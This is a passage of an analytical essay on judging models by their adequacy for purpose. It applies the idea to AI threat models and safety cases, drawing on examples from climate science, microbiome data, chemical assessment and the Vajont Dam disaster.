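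| Success | An independent team gets the same ranking from that year's incident records, after allowing for repairs made because of the warning |
| Failure | The sector ranked last has the largest losses, or an attack method missing from the model causes over a quarter of the losses in any sector |
| Harmless errors | All three estimates are wrong by about the same factor |
| Excluded uses | Setting the total budget; approving an AI system for release |
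| Expiry | An AI system solves harder test problems than any the analysts considered |

The row on failure is the hardest to fill in and the most useful. If the analysts can't think of any result that would count as failure, readers should treat the threat model as an illustration from the start.

Analysts could still protect themselves by stating a very weak purpose in advance, such as "to provoke discussion". They may do so, but then nobody should cite their estimate of a 5% chance of disaster as a reason to ban or allow an AI system. *AI 2027* took a bigger risk by naming accuracy as its goal. If a forecast like that fails, the forecasters can reasonably point out what is still useful in it, as long as they first say that it failed.

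### New uses for old models

Stating a model's purpose doesn't stop people from later using it for something else. Winsberg (2026), in *The Perverse Incentives of Climate Integration*, describes how this happens in climate research. Organisations that fund work on health, farming and fisheries increasingly want applicants to consider how climate change will affect whatever they study, which often means projecting local conditions 10 to 20 years ahead. But scientists design global climate models to project large-scale trends over many decades. Researchers who need the grant use the projections anyway, even though natural variation often outweighs the effect of greenhouse gases over 10 or 20 years and the models are especially unreliable about local rainfall.

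One of Winsberg's examples is LEAP, a Canadian model of asthma. Its developers wanted to know whether air filters would prevent enough childhood asthma to justify their cost. To find out, they needed to estimate air pollution in each of Canada's 296 census divisions over the next 12 years. They assumed that wildfire smoke would increase by 5.5%, with a range from 0 to 11%, based on a study of the United States.

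Winsberg thinks this was arguably the most reasonable choice, and he praises the team's openness about its assumptions. But he worries about what other people will infer from the model. The amount of smoke also depends on how people manage forests, for example by deliberately burning undergrowth to prevent larger fires. If health researchers assume that smoke will increase, opponents of deliberate burning could cite them at a council meeting as experts who think the practice is hopeless. The researchers would never have studied that question.

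Caveats don't reliably prevent this. Winsberg describes a study of freshwater fish in New Zealand that spends nearly four pages on its limitations. But the study also has a chart of how much of the river network each species would occupy by the end of the century in four climate scenarios, and anyone can copy the chart without the caveats.

His evidence that funders are to blame is mixed. He reports that one American agency returned proposals without review if they did not address climate risks or ways of reducing them. But some of the other calls for proposals he quotes only encourage research on climate and health, and one is about improving public health messages. None of these requires a 12-year local projection.

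Winsberg makes a stronger case about the archives that hold the models' results. Someone who downloads projected daily rainfall for Bangladesh can find out which model produced it and what units it uses, but not that some models' seasonal totals are wrong by more than 50%. He wants funders to pay for labels in the archives so that outsiders can see what each set of results is good for.

An AI risk model that gives only a lower bound could go the same way. Here is an invented example:

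1. Researchers study three of the eight ways in which an AI system could contribute to a catastrophe, and find a yearly risk of at least 0.04%. They want to compare countermeasures.
2. Someone summarises their work for policymakers and writes that the risk is 0.04%.
3. A regulator needs a rule soon and has no better model. It allows developers to release any system for which this model gives a risk below 0.1%.
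4. Developers work on the three risks that count towards the limit, and the figure falls to 0.02%. The other five add 0.2%, so the true total is more than twice the limit.

Nobody in this story lies, and the pressure on the regulator is realistic, since Europe's Code of Practice already asks developers for such estimates.

The regulator could have properly used the same model to refuse permission if it had given a risk of at least 0.15%, because the system would then have been over the limit whatever the researchers had left out. A result of "at least 0.04%" doesn't show whether the system is under the limit. So a sound lower bound can be good enough for refusing a release but not for approving one. The researchers could state this restriction alongside the number, for example as "at least 0.04%, from three of eight pathways; cannot support approval".

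This kind of drift is a reason to evaluate a model again for each new use, but a weak reason to stop judging models by purpose. The researchers' model was as good as it had ever been, so someone who judged only its overall quality would not have objected to the regulator's rule.

### When makers and users never meet

The person who carries out each new evaluation may know little about how the model was made. Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, extended Parker's approach from models to scientific data, which they think should also be judged by its adequacy for particular purposes. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, objects that this can be a poor way to evaluate data when one group generates it and another uses it.

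Wallis's example comes from research on the microbiome, the community of microbes that lives in a place such as the human gut. Scientists read the DNA in a sample, and software works out which microbes it came from. *Metagenomics tools employed in microbiome research, 2018-2023, per peer-reviewed publications* (2024) reports that nobody has established a single correct way to do this, so different programs may make different assumptions about what counts as evidence of a microbe. The dataset's compilers wanted to document these differences but could not, because published papers described their methods too inconsistently. *A cost and community perspective on the barriers to microbiome data reuse* (2025) surveyed over 700 microbiome researchers, many of whom had trouble with the records that accompany other people's data.

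This could leave an evaluator unable to judge adequacy. Suppose one laboratory wants a list of every microbe that might be in a sample, so it sets its software to report even the faintest trace. Years later, another laboratory downloads the list to find out whether a rare microbe causes a disease. The first laboratory couldn't have checked whether its data suited this later question, and the second can't check if it doesn't know about the setting.

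On Parker's definition, the data is either adequate for the second laboratory's purpose or not, even if neither laboratory can find out which. Wallis's objection therefore does not refute the definition, but it is serious for anyone who needs a practical test of adequacy.

Published threat models vary in how closely they resemble Wallis's problem. Gekker and colleagues begin with one official's decision, so they know exactly what the user needs. Murray and colleagues explain their steps and publish their figures, so strangers can check much of the work, though not everything an expert considered when making an estimate. A heavily redacted risk report comes closest, because the developer doesn't know everyone who will rely on it and the readers can't see the evidence.

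For now, threat modellers have an advantage over people who archive data, because there are few detailed threat models and a regulator can usually ask the people who wrote one what they meant. Asking will become harder if analysts start using AI to produce hundreds of threat models.

Makers can also help users they will never meet by publishing facts that matter for many purposes, such as which attacks they left out, which estimates were guesses, and whether they rounded up or down when in doubt. Those users can then finish the evaluation themselves. This wouldn't help readers of a redacted report, who need a reviewer who has seen the full version to evaluate it for them.

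### Purposes chosen by people with something to gain

Winsberg and Harvard hold in *Scientific Models and Decision-Making* that a model's user determines its purpose. The solar system was not a model of the atom until the physicist Niels Bohr used it as one. But a safety case has at least two users, and they may want different things from it. The developer wants permission to release its system, while the regulator wants to catch dangerous systems.

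Values affect even how much evidence is enough. In 1953, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that how sure we need to be before accepting a claim depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should demand more evidence that a batch of buckles is sound if they are for seat belts than if they are for trousers. Richard Jeffrey objected that one scientist might then have to accept and reject the same claim at once. For example, the evidence that a polio vaccine is safe might be enough to justify giving it to a monkey but not to a child.

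Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, solve this puzzle by including the purpose in the claim. "This claim about the buckles is adequate for making trouser belts" can be true even if the same claim is inadequate for making seat belts. They also argue that anyone who wants social values to count when scientists assess a claim must think the assessment has goals besides finding the truth. Judging adequacy for purpose makes those goals an explicit part of the assessment.

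Lusk and Elliott discuss a quicker method that California tested for assessing toxic chemicals. It misjudged safe chemicals as harmful, and harmful ones as safe, slightly more often than the standard method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 unassessed chemicals are on sale and 20 of them are toxic. In a year, the standard method covers 10 chemicals and catches 95% of the toxic ones among them, while the quick method covers all 100 and catches 90%. The standard method will catch about two toxic chemicals and the quick method 18. Lusk and Elliott deny that speed "trumps" accuracy in such a case, because protecting the public requires enough of both.

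This argument doesn't work as well for a developer defending a quick safety case. The chemicals were already on sale, so delay left people exposed to them. Delaying the release of a new AI system makes people wait for its benefits but also protects them from its dangers. Speed is therefore worth much less to the public than it was in California, though it may be worth just as much to the developer.

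The developer may also have less to lose from a mistake than the public does. In the earlier example, a release worth $1 billion and a catastrophe costing $1 trillion gave a risk limit of 0.1%. Suppose the developer would collect the whole $1 billion but could lose at most $100 billion, because that loss would bankrupt it. By its own calculation, any risk below 1% is worth taking. A safety case written to that standard could be honest and adequate for the developer's purpose, yet allow ten times as much risk as the public should accept.

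Stating the purpose clearly would reveal this problem but not solve it. Winsberg and Harvard (2022), writing about COVID-19 models, argue that modellers have continuing moral duties to clarify what a model is for and to assess whether it is adequate for that purpose. Cartwright and Ray (2023) reply in *Modelling Objectively* that a purpose can be clear and still be the wrong one.

Cartwright and Ray give the example of the Vajont Dam in northern Italy. On 9 October 1963, 273 million cubic metres of rock slid into its reservoir and sent a wave over the dam that killed more than 2,000 people. In their first studies of the site, the power company's engineers had mainly examined whether the rock on either side could support the dam. It could, and the dam is still standing. They had paid much less attention to whether a reservoir would make the mountain above it unstable, although local people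 knew the mountain was prone to landslides. Cartwright and Ray think everyone at the company might well have agreed on what those studies were for.

Later, the company asked how high it could fill the reservoir without endangering the nearby towns, which was the right question. Augusto Ghetti, who directed a hydraulics institute in Padua, built a scale model and concluded that 700 metres above sea level was safe. But he used gravel that slid more slowly than the real rock, and he never let both halves of the unstable slope fall at once. In 1963 both halves fell together, with the water at the level he had called safe. Recent computer simulations suggest that his figure was up to 75 metres too high.

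A developer would repeat the first mistake if it argued convincingly that customers could not misuse its system but ignored what the system might do when its own staff use it. It would repeat Ghetti's mistake if it tested each safeguard separately even though an attacker could defeat several together.

Cartwright and Ray think other engineers would probably have made the same mistake about the purpose of the first studies, because neither their profession nor Italian law required a wider survey. A well-meaning developer could likewise follow its industry's normal practice and overlook the same danger as everyone else. So people outside the industry, especially those at risk, need a say in what the safety case is for.

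*Towards principled adequacy for purpose in choosing evaluation methods* (2026) offers a procedure for choosing how to evaluate public programmes, a field in which many people treat randomised trials as the best method whatever the question. Under "Principled Adequacy for Purpose", evaluators first discuss with the people concerned what they value. Next they settle the purpose, consider what anyone could find out in the circumstances, decide what standards the work must meet, and only then choose a method. The method must be likely to give credible answers, treat people ethically, produce results that people can use, and be feasible.

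Schulte, who presents the framework in *Bridging Evidence and Action*, acknowledges that people can use it to rationalise a choice they have already made, and that the right purpose can still be hard to determine. If the developer pays for the discussion of purpose and picks the participants, they may settle on the purpose the developer already wanted.

The developer knows its system best and can propose the tests for a safety case. But it should not decide alone how much risk is acceptable, whose losses count, or how often the tests may pass a dangerous system, because other people would suffer most of the harm from a mistake. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report falls short of this standard, since the company itself judged that the benefits of its work outweighed the risks. Where no regulator sets these conditions, independent reviewers could publish their own before they read the safety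 case, and then judge it by both their conditions and the developer's.

### Does judging by purpose make accuracy optional?

Another objection to Parker's account is that it is too narrow, because scientists sometimes want only to describe something accurately. She replies that accurate description can itself be a purpose, and that people may study how accurate a model is before deciding what to use it for. The second reply is more helpful in practice. For example, MITRE's catalogue of what attackers do is useful to analysts with very different aims, and its makers could hardly have evaluated it separately for each aim.

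Another objection is that the account blames models for their users' failings, such as an official's trouble with an accurate forty-page threat model. Parker replies that the verdict applies only to that context of use and doesn't imply that the model should change. This is fair, but analysts shouldn't use it as another excuse. Anyone who publishes "at least 0.04%" can expect some readers to drop the "at least", and should write with those readers in mind.

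The most important of these objections is that judging models by purpose obscures the value of accuracy by treating it as one desirable feature among others, such as speed and ease of use. Parker agrees that very accurate models are often the best, but argues that a model with the wrong practical features can also stop people from achieving their goals.

Winsberg and Harvard illustrate this with a subway map. Passengers don't mind if the map gets the distances between stations wrong, or if the line it shows in orange isn't really orange. They would mind if it showed two separate stations as a single dot, because they would think they could change trains there. So the map only has to be accurate about what helps passengers find their way.

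But a subway map is easy to test, because many passengers use it every day and some would complain if it misled them. Nobody can test a model of an AI catastrophe this way, so the main reason to believe that such a model is adequate will usually be that it represents the important causes correctly. Accuracy about those causes is then indispensable as evidence of adequacy, even though Parker's definition doesn't require it. A model that works only because its errors cancel out may also stop working when conditions change, as in the earlier example of the miscounted attackers.

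Different jobs also require accuracy about different things. A regulator approving a release needs a risk estimate that is not too low, while an official setting priorities needs to be right about which countermeasures work. Someone explaining a danger has to get the mechanism right.

Accuracy matters least when the purpose is red-teaming. A red team can start from a threat model that is almost entirely false and still find a real flaw, because the test shows whether the flaw exists. But if the team finds nothing and wants to report that the system is safe, it needs an accurate account of what attackers can do.
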